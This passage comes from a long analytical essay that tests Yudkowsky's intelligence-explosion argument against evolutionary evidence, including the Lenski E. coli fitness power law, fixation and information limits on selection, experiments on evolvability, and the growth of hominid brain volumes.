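Here t is the number of generations and w is the average fitness of the populations. The hyperbola never rises above 1.7007, whereas the power law has no upper limit. The power law fitted the data much better. When Wiser and colleagues fitted both formulas to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted later fitness accurately, while the hyperbola underestimated it.

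In *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015) extended the test to 60,000 generations. They ran more than 1,100 competitions with samples from nine of the populations, since the other three no longer suited the standard method. Between 40,000 and 60,000 generations, average fitness rose by 5.1 per cent. The power law had predicted 3.9 per cent and the hyperbola 1.3 per cent. Over the second half of that period, which supplied no data for fitting either formula, fitness rose by 2.7 per cent, while the power law had predicted 1.7 per cent and the hyperbola 0.5 per cent. The power law was more accurate, and even it underestimated the gains, so the data show no sign of a ceiling.

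Fitness can increase without a ceiling and still increase very slowly. The power law, extended millions of generations into the future, gives growth rates that some other bacteria already reach in ideal conditions.

### From the exponent to β

For a fixed optimiser whose product starts at a quality of 1, the equation from the previous section gives A = (1 + βPt)^(1/β). The fitted power law has the same form. Matching the constants gives 1/β = 0.0950 and βP = 0.00515, so β is about 10.5 and P is about 0.0005. Fitness therefore initially grows by about 0.05 per cent per generation.

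With a β of 10.5, each 10 per cent gain in fitness takes 2.7 times as long as the one before, because 1.1^10.5 is about 2.7. On the fitted curve, the successive gains take this long:

| Fitness at start | Fitness at end | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.10 | 340 |
| 1.10 | 1.21 | 910 |
| 1.21 | 1.33 | 2,500 |
| 1.33 | 1.46 | 6,800 |
| 1.46 | 1.61 | 18,600 |
| 1.61 | 1.77 | 50,600 |

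Together these six gains take nearly 80,000 generations, a little less than the experiment has run so far. Doubling the ancestor's fitness would take about 286,000 generations, or almost 120 years of daily transfers, and the next doubling would take about 175,000 years.

Feedback would hardly help when difficulty rises this steeply. If the bacteria improved their own optimiser with λ = 1, fitness would eventually grow as t^0.105 instead of t^0.095. If finding better minds were this hard, an intelligence explosion would need a λ above 10.5.

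That comparison depends on the unit, however, because w^10.5 rises linearly and so has a β of 1. To apply the bacterial figure to minds, we would have to know how gains in fitness correspond to gains in cognitive ability, and there are reasons to doubt that the two are proportional.

Relative fitness compares growth rates, and a bacterium can divide only so much faster, however well designed it is. A small difference in growth rate can also lead to a large difference in population. If the ancestor doubles five times in a day, a strain with a fitness of 1.7 doubles 8.5 times, so from an equal start it ends the day about 11 times as numerous.

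Higher relative fitness also doesn't mean that a strain does better in every respect. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone. Fitness measures how well an organism competes with particular rivals in a particular place. An animal with a brain twice as good at solving problems might have 2 per cent more offspring, or no more if the extra tissue needs too much food.

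### Why the gains shrink

Biologists have two main explanations for the slowdown. One is diminishing-returns epistasis, in which a beneficial mutation helps less in an organism that is already fitter. (Epistasis means that one mutation's effect depends on other mutations.) Earlier work on the first five mutations to spread through one of Lenski's populations found this pattern.

The other is clonal interference, or competition between beneficial mutations. Without sex, two helpful mutations that arise in different cells cannot come together in one descendant. The two lineages compete until one displaces the other, and the losing lineage's helpful mutation disappears. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski showed that a simple model with both effects produces a power law.

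But *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve does little to distinguish between competing models of the slowdown, including some in which mutations don't interact directly. Choosing between them requires measuring the mutations themselves.

One such experiment tracked how beneficial mutations spread in bacteria from different stages of the long-term experiment. Johnson, Reddy and Desai (2023) explain in *Epistasis and evolution* that the average benefit of these mutations fell sharply as fitness rose. They conclude that this is the main reason for the slowdown, rather than a supply of equally good mutations running out.

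In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues measured the supply of beneficial mutations directly. They inserted pieces of DNA at more than 100,000 places in the genomes of the ancestor and of later bacteria, then let the resulting mutants compete. In one population, the share of insertions that were beneficial fell from 6.8 per cent in the ancestor to 4.3 per cent at 2,000 generations and 3.2 per cent at 15,000. The share that were harmful stayed at about 20 per cent.

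This decline is far too small to explain the slowdown by itself. On the fitted curve, proportional improvement was about 11 times slower at 2,000 generations than at the start, and about 78 times slower at 15,000. The share of helpful insertions had fallen by only about a third at 2,000 generations and about half at 15,000. Smaller benefits from each helpful mutation and competition between lineages must account for most of the rest, unless insertions are a poor guide to mutations in general. They may be a poor guide, because an insertion usually disables a gene, whereas some later adaptations fine-tune genes.

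The number of helpful mutations fell slowly, but the set of mutations that helped changed almost completely. Only 5.9 per cent of the insertions that helped the ancestor still helped at 2,000 generations. Most had become neutral, and 17 per cent had become harmful. Most of those that helped at 2,000 generations had been neutral or harmful in the ancestor. Couce and colleagues suggest that many early mutations were redundant, because once one had switched off an unneeded process, others that would do the same brought no further benefit.

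New opportunities for improvement therefore keep coming within reach as old ones disappear. This helps explain why fitness is still rising after tens of thousands of generations, but the new opportunities haven't been good enough to stop the rise from slowing.

How the optimiser searches also affects which improvements remain. Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, note that beneficial mutations run out fastest among the types an organism produces most often. So β depends partly on the optimiser, and the same designs could be easier to improve with a different search method.

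### The population that learned to eat citrate

The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. For about 31,000 generations, none of the populations made much use of it. Then one evolved the ability to grow on it, and the new food supported several times as many cells.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) restarted evolution from frozen samples of that population. Citrate eaters evolved again more readily from later samples than from earlier ones, which suggests that earlier mutations had made the ability more likely to evolve. How soon it evolves also depends partly on the conditions. Taylor's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* describes later work in which scientists got bacteria to show the trait sooner, so the long wait doesn't prove that the change was intrinsically difficult.

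The larger population also gave selection more cells to act on. In *Life's Story Continues*, Yudkowsky described this kind of feedback, in which an adaptation that extracts more resources supports a larger population and so increases optimisation power. The mutation opened up further improvements, as products of optimisation usually do, and also slightly strengthened the optimiser without changing its method.

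The estimate of 10.5 for β does not reflect the experiment's most dramatic innovation, because Wiser and colleagues excluded this population once the standard competitions stopped giving usable results for it.

### When the mutation rate rises

Optimisation power also changed in populations that kept eating only glucose. Three of the nine populations that Lenski and colleagues tested had become mutators, with point mutations (changes to single letters of DNA) about 100 times as frequent as in the ancestor. These three were fitter than all six others at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations.

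Because β is so high, a small lead in fitness represents a lot of searching. On the fitted curve, a population 5 per cent fitter than another at the same date has done about 1.7 times as much effective search. The average curve also includes the mutators' faster progress, so β would probably be somewhat higher if the mutation rate had stayed fixed.

More mutations don't always help. In a fourth population, mobile pieces of DNA caused many insertions by jumping around the genome. This population was at least 4 per cent less fit than any other in the test, and it gained the least between 40,000 and 60,000 generations. If fitness alone determined the remaining room for improvement, the least fit population should have improved fastest. Lenski and colleagues suggest that it got stuck in a poor region of the fitness landscape, and conjecture that this happened because insertions tend to break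 genes and leave fewer ways to refine them.

A raised mutation rate isn't necessarily permanent either, because most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. According to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's website, the rate may fall in stages, because a cell whose rate drops from 100 times the original to 50 times avoids half the extra harm but still produces 50 times as many beneficial mutations as a cell that returns to the original rate.

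### Population size and speed

Yudkowsky's guess that the speed of evolution rises with the logarithm of population size is a good one for asexual organisms. Desai, Fisher and Murray (2007), in *The speed of evolution and maintenance of variation in asexual populations*, predicted that the speed increases with the logarithm of both population size and mutation rate. They then evolved asexual yeast at a range of population sizes and mutation rates, and the results agreed with the theory.

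The evidence supported the guess better than the reasoning behind it, which was that the best mutation found by a larger population would be better. In the yeast, evolution depended mainly on several mutations of moderate effect accumulating in the same lineage. While one beneficial mutation is spreading, others arise in the cells that carry it, and the lineages that accumulate the most outcompete the rest. A larger population contains more such lineages, but most of them lose, so much of the extra search is wasted.

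De Visser and colleagues (1999) had already found this kind of waste in *E. coli*. In *Diminishing returns from mutation supply rate in asexual populations*, they compared strains with different mutation rates in populations of different sizes. Extra mutations sped up adaptation only in populations that were small or started out well adapted. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Asexual Hypermutators Adapting to a Novel Environment* also reports results generally inconsistent with faster adaptation at higher mutation rates. These findings make the mutators' modest lead less surprising, but also suggest the logarithmic rule doesn't hold in every setting.

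Population size is also hard to vary on its own. In a later experiment listed among the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's publications, researchers changed the daily dilution, which altered the number of generations and how much diversity survived each transfer. The mildest dilution, twofold, also changed which traits selection favoured.

The number of organisms is therefore a poor measure of optimisation power in the growth equation. If a hominid population grew tenfold, selection would not necessarily work ten times as fast. But the logarithmic rule doesn't apply directly to hominids, because sex can combine beneficial mutations that would otherwise compete.

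### A simple, constant environment

The constant environment is the experiment's main strength as a test of a fixed optimiser, but it may also make the slowdown unrepresentative. The bacteria face one food shortage, at one temperature, with no predators. Such a population has few problems to solve, and it will solve the easiest first. The Scientist's *Constant Evolution* quotes the evolutionary biologist Louise Johnson, who called the set-up "quite an abstract concept" because real environments change all the time.

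The early mutations support this objection. Couce and colleagues found that more than half of them probably disabled genes. Bacteria in a flask no longer need many of their abilities, so disabling genes is an easy way to improve, but only a limited number of genes are useful to disable. An animal under pressure to solve new problems may not have the same supply of quick gains, and wouldn't necessarily use them up in the same way.

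Still, the slowdown doesn't seem to require an especially simple environment. Wiser (2015) found that the fitness of digital organisms, small self-copying programs in a system called Avida, followed the same power-law pattern in both the simplest environment and the most complex one. *Adaptation of the yeast gene knockout collection is near-perfectly predicted by fitness* reports experiments on almost every viable yeast strain with one gene deleted. Under several quite different selection pressures, the less fit strains adapted much faster, and initial fitness explained virtually all the heritable differences in how fast strains adapted.

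Theory also suggests that returns should diminish. Johnson and colleagues describe models in which each mutation interacts with many other genes. A fitter organism has more combinations of genes that work well together, so a new mutation can disrupt more of them. One such model predicts that the rate of adaptation falls as a power of time, without assuming anything specific to glucose or bacteria.

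These results answer the objection that the laboratory environment is too simple better than the objection that it is too constant. Even a complex environment can stay the same, whereas in nature an organism's rivals and parasites evolve along with it. When a rival improves, it can create a new problem for the organism, and a solution that would bring little benefit in an unchanging flask may then bring a large one.

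The pattern is also less reliable between very different organisms. Johnson and colleagues cite an experiment with four distantly related strains of *E. coli*, of which the two most different shared only 57 per cent of their genes. Among slightly altered versions of the same strain, the less fit ones adapted faster, but this did not hold between strains. A comparable experiment with other strains did find larger gains in the less fit ones. If fitness is an uncertain guide to the room for improvement even within one species of bacterium, we can't infer from the flask experiments how quickly better brains became harder to find. The experiments do show that natural selection can face steeply rising difficulty, so anyone claiming that it didn't in hominids would need evidence from hominids.

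## Sex, mutation rates and other changes in how evolution searches

Yudkowsky assumes in his argument that the power of natural selection stayed roughly constant, at least for long stretches, even though nobody holds its conditions steady outside a laboratory. Population geneticists can measure that power by how often and how fast a helpful mutation spreads, or by how much information selection can add to a species in each generation.

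### How a helpful mutation spreads

Suppose that a mutation's bearers leave, on average, 1 + s times as many offspring as other members of the population. The mutation reaches fixation when every member carries it. In a large population of N individuals, the usual approximations are:

Probability of fixation = 2s

Generations to fixation = 2 ln(N)/s

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, calculates that a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage, which is large for a single mutation, has only a 6 per cent chance of reaching fixation. Bad luck eliminates most new mutations while few individuals carry them. If the mutation does reach fixation, it takes about 875 generations in a population of 500,000 and 768 in a population of 100,000. The size of the advantage matters far more than the size of the population, since a 1 per cent advantage in a population of a million takes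 2,763 generations.

The same number of generations takes much longer in some species than in others. In Lenski's flasks of bacteria, 875 generations take a little over four months. In humans, at 25 years per generation, they take about 22,000 years.

A mutation that dies out may arise again, but the wait can be long. Yudkowsky assumes one copying error per 100 million DNA letters in each generation. In a population of a million, a particular error then turns up about once every hundred generations, and each time it has a 6 per cent chance of spreading. On average, about 1,700 generations pass before a copy that will spread appears.

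Adaptations with several interdependent parts evolve even more slowly. Suppose that mutation B gives a 5 per cent advantage, but only to organisms that also carry mutation A. While 1 per cent of the population carries A, B's average advantage is 0.05 per cent and its chance of fixation is 0.1 per cent. In practice, A has to spread before B can. Mutations that don't depend on one another can spread at the same time, so although one improvement takes 875 generations, improvements can arrive more often than that.

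The 2s rule also breaks down in small populations. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Evolutions Are Stupid But Work Anyways*, a later discussion of the essay, supplied a fuller formula:

Probability of fixation = (1 − e^(−2s))/(1 − e^(−4Ns))

A mutation with a fitness advantage of one part in 100,000 is 40 times as likely to reach fixation as a neutral one in a population of a million, but only about 1.2 times as likely in a population of 10,000. Selection therefore misses most small improvements in a small population, even though mutation and reproduction work the same way in both.

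### Limits in bits per generation

A bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines two parents with 16 children, of whom two survive to breed. Selection cuts the possibilities to an eighth, which provides 3 bits of information. He estimates that mammals gain roughly 1 bit per generation, partly because selection doesn't reliably pick the fittest. He also tried to derive a limit of 25 megabytes on the useful information in the human genome, but according to *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, a computer simulation contradicted it.

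Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a similar limit that he first published in 1995. He measures information in an organism's traits rather than its DNA. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection makes them all blue, the species gains one bit. Worden argues that when each couple has n offspring, the species gains at most log₂(n/2) bits per generation in the long run, which is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for 16. This limit applies to all the traits under selection combined, so he expects the brain to gain less than 1 bit per generation.

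In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer for sexual species. In his model, as Worden describes it, a genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good sites. The population doubles each generation and the fitter half survives. If new variation comes only from mutation, the population gains up to about one good site per generation. If it comes from recombination, in which offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' genes, the gain is of order √G. For the human genome, which Worden puts at around 100 million bits, that would be about 10,000 good sites per generation.

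A genome of 10,000 sites shows why sex makes such a difference. Random genomes have 5,000 good sites on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and keeping the better half of the population raises the average by about 40. Recombination then restores nearly all the variation for the next round of selection. Without recombination, repeated selection soon leaves only copies of the best genomes, and further progress requires new mutations.

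However, in the sense used in the eye-colour example, the 40 extra good sites amount to less than half a bit rather than 40 bits. The first round raises the frequency of the good version of each site only from 50 to 50.4 per cent, and the half-bit is the total for all 10,000 sites. But the information grows with the square of the shift. After about ten generations, the frequency would be around 53 per cent and the total around 26 bits, although ten halvings of the population supply only ten bits of selection. Part of the dispute is therefore about units, but in this model sex does beat a limit of one bit per generation.

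Worden's main objection is to adding up the effects of genes in this way. The Krebs cycle, a chain of reactions that cells use to extract energy, needs all its enzymes. Worden says fitness should at least be a product of such contributions, which is zero if any of them is zero. But multiplication alone is not enough to defend his limit. MacKay's model keeps the fitter half of the population, so only the ranking matters, and multiplying positive contributions gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. The objection holds when parts are useless without one another, as they may be in a new organ. It is weaker for a trait such as height, which many genes each alter slightly.

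Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove more generally that the information gained per generation can't exceed the population size multiplied by a measure of how much fitness varies, or twice that amount when selection acts on both parents. Real populations may gain far less, but the bound sets no universal limit of one bit per generation. They also find that selection accumulates information most efficiently when it acts weakly on many sites, and they note that genetic surveys show this structure in many traits.

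In both the formulas and the bounds, selection's power depends on things that organisms can change, such as how many offspring they have, the size of their population and whether they mix their genes.

### Cells, DNA and sex

A change alters the search method if it affects how variants arise, how they combine or what selection acts on. If the procedure stays the same but can reach better designs, only the search neighbourhood has changed. *Life's Story Continues* sorts the major events in the history of life in roughly this way, with mixed success.

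Cells made a set of genes share a fate. Before cells, a molecule that made something useful also benefited nearby molecules, including those that contributed nothing. A membrane kept the benefits inside. Yudkowsky thinks that cells mainly enriched the neighbourhood, by allowing molecules to specialise, and calls it a matter of taste whether they also changed the optimiser. A commenter doubted that anyone knew the purpose of the first membranes, which may simply have sped up reactions by keeping chemicals close together. Whatever their original benefit, cells changed what selection acts on, from single molecules to groups of them, so by the test above they altered the method.

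DNA separated the storage of a design from the job of carrying it out, which opened up designs that were out of reach when one molecule did both jobs. It also made copying more accurate. Accuracy limits how much information selection can preserve, because selection can't build on a long design if almost every copy is faulty. With a 1 per cent chance of error per letter, only about one in 23,000 copies of a 1,000-letter genome is free of errors. With a 0.1 per cent chance, more than a third are.

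Sex is the clearest change of method, because it lets helpful mutations from different ancestors combine in one descendant. Cohen and Kessler, in *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations*, modelled a simpler kind of gene exchange, in which bacteria take up genes from their surroundings. It sped up evolution dramatically in populations of intermediate size. *Analytic approach to the evolutionary effects of genetic exchange*, a mathematical treatment of this type of model, finds that a much higher mutation rate could have a similar effect only if mutations were unbiased. As organisms become better adapted, more mutations are harmful, so a higher rate does more damage. Exchange does no such damage in the model, although in real organisms it can join fragments of genes that don't work together. Cohen and Kessler, like MacKay, add up the effects of genes, so the size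 of the speed-up is uncertain where genes depend strongly on one another.

Even if sex speeds up evolution, that doesn't explain how it arose. Females that reproduce without males can pass on their genes at twice the rate, so a mutation for asexual reproduction should take over the species. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call this the twofold cost of sex, and add that in many groups asexual reproduction keeps reappearing but ultimately fails. Yudkowsky argues that a change to the optimiser must give its bearers some advantage within about two generations, whatever it would do for their distant descendants. He thinks such changes are rare for this reason, not because evolution's method would be hard to improve. A commenter replied that the long-term benefit of sex may also be a short-term one. For example, parasites adapt to the parents, and offspring with new combinations of genes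 may escape them.

### Modular bodies and variable mutation rates

An animal's cells share one genome but specialise in different jobs. According to Yudkowsky, this specialisation made a vast range of new designs possible without changing how evolution searched, and the search method changed little between the first sexual animals and humans.

That verdict is debatable, because development determines what a mutation does. If the same genes build every segment of a body, one mutation can lengthen all the segments together. If each segment has its own genes, the same change needs many mutations. The organism's development therefore helps to shape its search neighbourhood, even when the mutation rate and the rule of selection stay the same. Yudkowsky had this difficulty with DNA. He joked that his abstractions were "already breaking down", and suggested that anything that reorganises the neighbourhood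 so drastically should perhaps count as a change to the optimiser.

Mutation rates are easier to classify, since they are part of how evolution searches. The mutators in Lenski's flasks evolved higher rates across the whole genome. Rates can also rise in just part of the genome. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of cone snails' venom genes, which mutate very fast, and noted that nobody knows how many such mechanisms exist.

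Mate choice was another proposed candidate. When females choose among males, their brains do some of the selecting, and the genes that build brains are among those selected. Mate choice changes which traits succeed without changing mutation or recombination, but it does give brains, a product of evolution, a direct part in the optimisation.

### Fewer births and longer generations

While cells, DNA and sex improved evolution's search method, the lineages that led to large animals lost resources. A billion bacteria that each divide once an hour would produce almost nine trillion new cells a year. A million early humans with 25-year generations, having just enough children to replace themselves, would produce 40,000 births a year, fewer by a factor of more than 200 million.

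The gap between bacteria and large animals is smaller in mutations than in births. At Yudkowsky's error rate, a human baby has around 60 new mutations across its two copies of the genome, each about three billion letters long, whereas most bacterial divisions produce none. Sexual populations also lose fewer helpful mutations to competition between lineages. But most large animals produce far fewer variants per year than bacteria do, and in their smaller populations chance overrides more small advantages.

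*Information theory and FOOM*, a blog essay, claims that the rate at which evolution generates information has been falling. It compares the first AI to the first eukaryote, a cell with a nucleus, which suddenly made a large range of new organisms possible. The claim of a falling rate is plausible if one counts only trials, but much harder to check if one also counts changes in how evolution searches.

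A decline in evolution's resources could help Yudkowsky's case. If brains kept improving while evolution made fewer trials, better brains may have been easier to find than a record of steady progress suggests. This follows only if nothing else made up for the lost trials. Sex, stronger selection for intelligence or more useful variants within reach of mutation could have done so, and nobody has combined these factors into one figure for optimisation power.

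### Can evolution learn to search?

Baum objected in 2006 that evolution "evolves to evolve better". As Yudkowsky quotes him, evolution does this by finding meaningful chunks that it can then put together in new ways. Baum also argued that the top level of an intelligent system may have to be simple. An auctioneer, for example, needs only to compare bids and pick the highest, while the bidders hold all the knowledge. Improving the lower levels could make the system more intelligent without changing the auctioneer. If the same is true of evolution, its unchanged basic rule doesn't show that its power stayed constant.

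Yudkowsky replied that the argument about levels made little difference, because an AI could use all of its intelligence to improve itself. He also pointed out that people can't make their neurons run a million times faster by thinking. This is a good answer about brains, but it doesn't address what Baum said about evolution.

The computer scientist Richard Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry developed a more exact version of the idea in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016). A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its connections, and can then handle new examples that resemble the old ones. Genes also form networks, in which they switch one another on and off, and mutations adjust the strength of these connections. If selection repeatedly favours animals whose front and hind legs have the same length, mutations that link the growth of the two pairs will tend to spread.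 A later mutation that lengthens one pair will then lengthen both, so past selection has made a useful variant more likely. Watson and Szathmáry argue that this requires no more foresight than learning does, since both rely on new conditions resembling old ones.

Many population geneticists accept that organisms differ in evolvability, their capacity to produce useful heritable variation, but doubt that selection favours it for its own sake. Selection favours genes that help now. A gene that will help only distant descendants may vanish by chance, and selection will remove it if it reduces fitness in the meantime. Sex makes evolvability even harder to select for, because recombination separates a gene that causes helpful mutations from those mutations. On this view, evolvability is often a by-product of traits that spread for other reasons. According to Pelabon, Voje and Walling (2025), researchers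 have worked since the 1990s to explain how evolvability itself evolves.

Baum could still be partly right despite this doubt, because a by-product can make evolution more effective. The link between the legs would be an example if it spread because it made animals run better. But the doubt does count against the idea that evolution steadily improves its own method, since nothing ensures that by-products will be useful or accumulate.

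### Bacteria that evolved a switch

*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) tested whether selection could direct mutations towards useful results. The experiment used *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium with two forms that suit different conditions. One form makes cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of the liquid, while the other makes no cellulose and grows once a mat exists.

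Each of four populations had eight lineages, which had to evolve back and forth between the two forms. A lineage had six days to produce a mutant without cellulose and three days to produce one with it. The researchers started each new round from a single colony of the required form, so the next change always needed a new mutation. A lineage that failed went extinct, and a randomly chosen survivor took its place. Selection thus acted on cells within each flask and on whole lineages, according to how reliably they produced the next form.

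Two of the four populations became mutators, with mutation rates about 300 and 350 times the original across the genome. One died out after 48 changes of form. In the fourth, mutations became concentrated in one part of one gene.

Barnett and colleagues reconstructed how this happened from more than 500 mutations. At first, changes in many different genes switched the bacteria between forms. Later, changes in a single regulatory gene caused most of the switches, usually through the gain or loss of a seven-letter stretch of DNA. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so seven extra letters garble the rest of the gene and disable it, and removing them makes it work again. Repeated stretches are easy to miscopy because the two strands of DNA can slip and pair in the wrong place. Each extra copy therefore makes further gains and losses more likely.

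One extra copy raised the rate of such errors in the gene to hundreds of times the original, and five extra copies raised it to more than 10,000 times the original. The rate elsewhere in the genome didn't rise. Cells that inherited the first duplication were about five times as likely to survive the next change as cells with other mutations. As switching by this mechanism became common, the share of lineages that failed at each change fell from 26 to 10 per cent.

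In a follow-up, the researchers cut the population to a thirtieth and allowed only 24 hours per change. Most of the 32 lineages made the first change by losing their extra copy, and all of those lineages went extinct at the next change. The survivors descended from lineages that had gained copies. By the end they had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16.

The experiment offers an answer to the usual doubt. Each mutation that prepared the gene for rapid switching had helped the cell at the time by producing the form it needed. Some also made the cell read the gene more often, which made copying errors there more likely. Selection between lineages then favoured those in which this side effect was useful. In the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight*, Paul Rainey described the result as a glimpse of how evolution can gain "what appears to be 'foresight'".

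The mechanism improved the optimiser only in a limited way. It made the bacteria far more likely to make one particular change, between two forms they had produced many times before, but no better at finding unfamiliar designs in general. An enormous rise in the local error rate reduced failures by only about three fifths, partly because the large flasks already supplied plenty of mutations.

The repeated stretch also had a wider benefit, because a lineage that switches early has more time left to adapt in other ways. Of the changes from mat-former to non-mat-former that used the stretch, 21 per cent came with additional mutations, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Tests suggested that at least some of the additional mutations were helpful.

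Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they enforced selection between lineages very strictly, and that such conditions are probably uncommon in nature. Disease-causing bacteria may experience these conditions, because they repeatedly have to evade a host's immune system and often pass between hosts in small numbers. They also have many genes with mutation-prone repeats. But large animals evolving new abilities rarely face the same two demands in alternation.

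### Constant within an epoch

In 2008 Hanson tested Yudkowsky's theory by checking whether the biggest jumps in growth came with the biggest changes to the optimiser. His test, *Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism*, from the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky, also covered the fossil record. It listed five dramatic events: the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, threadlike bacteria at 3.5 billion, single-celled eukaryotes at 1.8 billion, sexual eukaryotes at 1.1 billion and animals at 0.6 billion. Perhaps two changed the optimiser, and none introduced a new one. Hanson admitted that the fossil record is too poor for a close match, but he found little support there for the theory.

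Yudkowsky answered that sex should have shortened the time a new adaptation takes to replace an old one, and raised the amount of genetic information a species can maintain. Neither effect would be obvious in fossils. Sex might even have led to fewer new species, since interbreeding holds a population together. Hanson replied that if the theory's terms didn't connect to the historical record, he hoped they connected to other data.

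The fossil comparison is weak evidence either way, but Yudkowsky's defence makes his claim untestable. He treats a change to the optimiser as the start of a new epoch, so evolution's power is constant within each epoch by definition. Testing the claim would require setting the boundaries on other grounds, such as the date when sex arose, and then measuring evolution's power between them.

By that test, evolution's power is not strictly constant. Bacteria changed their mutation rates within a few decades in Lenski's laboratory and within three years in Rainey's, with no sign of a new epoch. Population size and generation time, which also affect selection's power, vary enormously even among sexually reproducing animals.

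Even so, the changes seen within an epoch have mostly been local, like the repeated stretch of DNA, or reversible, like a raised mutation rate. No experiment has shown them building on one another so that each improvement in the search method makes the next one easier. In the growth equation, λ for natural selection is not zero, but there is no evidence that it has stayed large for long. Baum was therefore right that weak and strong self-improvement differ by degree, but Yudkowsky can still argue that an AI able to rewrite its whole search method would be much further along that scale.

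For the hominid line, there is evidence that evolution's search method stayed constant, so the claim doesn't depend on how we define the method. Cells, DNA, sex and the basic plan of animal development all long predate hominids, and biologists know of no comparable change since. It is less certain that the inputs stayed constant, because selection for intelligence may have strengthened. By the fixation formulas, doubling the advantage of a slightly better brain doubles the share of such mutations that become fixed and halves the time each one takes.

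## The growth of hominid brains

Bacteria in Lenski's flasks took longer and longer to make each improvement. Yudkowsky's argument depends on natural selection having improved hominid minds without taking exponentially more time for each step. The main evidence comes from fossil skulls, because the volume inside a skull is a good estimate of brain size.

### Seven million years of skulls

The volumes below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023). Some of the dates come from a genetic study, *The emergence of genetic variants linked to brain and cognitive traits*. Chimpanzees have an average endocranial volume of 405 ml.

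| Species | When it lived (years ago) | Average volume (ml) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 7 million | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Ardipithecus ramidus* | 4.5–4.3 million | 300–350 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | from about 2.8 million | 609 | 6 |
| Early African *Homo erectus* | from about 1.9 million | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | from about 700,000 | 1,227 | 6 |
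| Neanderthals | until about 40,000 | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | 300,000–12,000 | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | present | 1,330 | over 500 |

Several of these averages rest on very few skulls, and different methods can give different volumes for the same skull. One from Ngawi in Java measured 870 ml by water displacement and 959 ml by digital reconstruction. Not every lineage followed the trend. *Homo naledi* lived about 300,000 years ago and had a brain of around 512 ml, and the one measured skull of *Homo floresiensis*, from about 100,000 years ago, had a volume of 426 ml.

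Anthropologists have long disagreed about whether brains grew gradually or in jumps. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) merged 14 earlier data sets into one series of 233 fossils. In this series, brain volume hardly changed from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million, levelled off until 0.7 million and then rose again until about 10,000 years ago. These boundaries are uncertain by several hundred thousand years. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* cites an estimate of 2.1 million years ago for the start of the first rise, while *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* puts it at around 2.5 million.

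Spells of growth could occur within species as well as in jumps between them. On the jump theory, brain size stays much the same within each species, and the average rises because larger-brained species replace smaller-brained ones. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tested this with 285 skulls, allowing for body size and for uncertainty about dates and family trees. They found that brains grew within species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. The number of times a lineage had split did not predict its brain size. Ben-Dor and Barkai (2026), in *Through Time and Across Traits*, cite a separate analysis in which change within lineages accounts for 64 to 88 per cent of the growth.

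Tattersall and colleagues still regard the growth as highly episodic, and object that their field recognises too few species. If researchers treat two species as one, the replacement of one by the other looks like gradual growth. Püschel and colleagues partly addressed this objection by trying several classifications, which made no substantial difference, but they could only try classifications already proposed. The evidence now favours growth within species at an uneven pace. Ben-Dor and Barkai note that a weak but persistent pressure would produce this pattern, with a trend over millions of years and many pauses and reversals.

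### How long each step took

On Gingerich's best-fitting line for the whole period, brain volume doubled about every 1.7 million years, so each 10 per cent gain took about 230,000 years throughout. In the bacteria, each 10 per cent gain in fitness took 2.7 times as long as the one before. If volume measured ability and selection had constant power, the difficulty exponent β would be about 0 for hominid brains, compared with 10.5 for bacterial fitness.

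Yudkowsky's 2013 report makes the comparison with named species, putting 3.2 million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*. He acknowledges that these are just three labelled points in the fossil record, and that the earlier interval may have contained much less cognitive progress than the later one. He answers that brain sizes, tools, campfires and the throat shapes needed for speech all seem to have progressed at a steady or slightly increasing rate.

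The brain sizes support him. The one known skull of the earliest *Australopithecus* species is about 3.8 million years old and held a brain of around 370 ml. Based on the table, brains then grew by about 240 ml per million years up to early *Homo erectus*, and by about 420 ml per million years from then to the first *Homo sapiens*, but the doubling time changed little, from about 1.6 to 1.9 million years.

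Stone tools match brain growth less well. According to Tattersall and colleagues, hominids began making them before 2.8 million years ago, but their brains did not grow at the time. Ben-Dor and Barkai report that the number of separate steps in making a tool stayed nearly flat until about 600,000 years ago and then rose. The number therefore changed little during the main earlier period of brain growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago. The later rise is also hard to attribute to better brains alone, because toolmakers could learn from earlier toolmakers.

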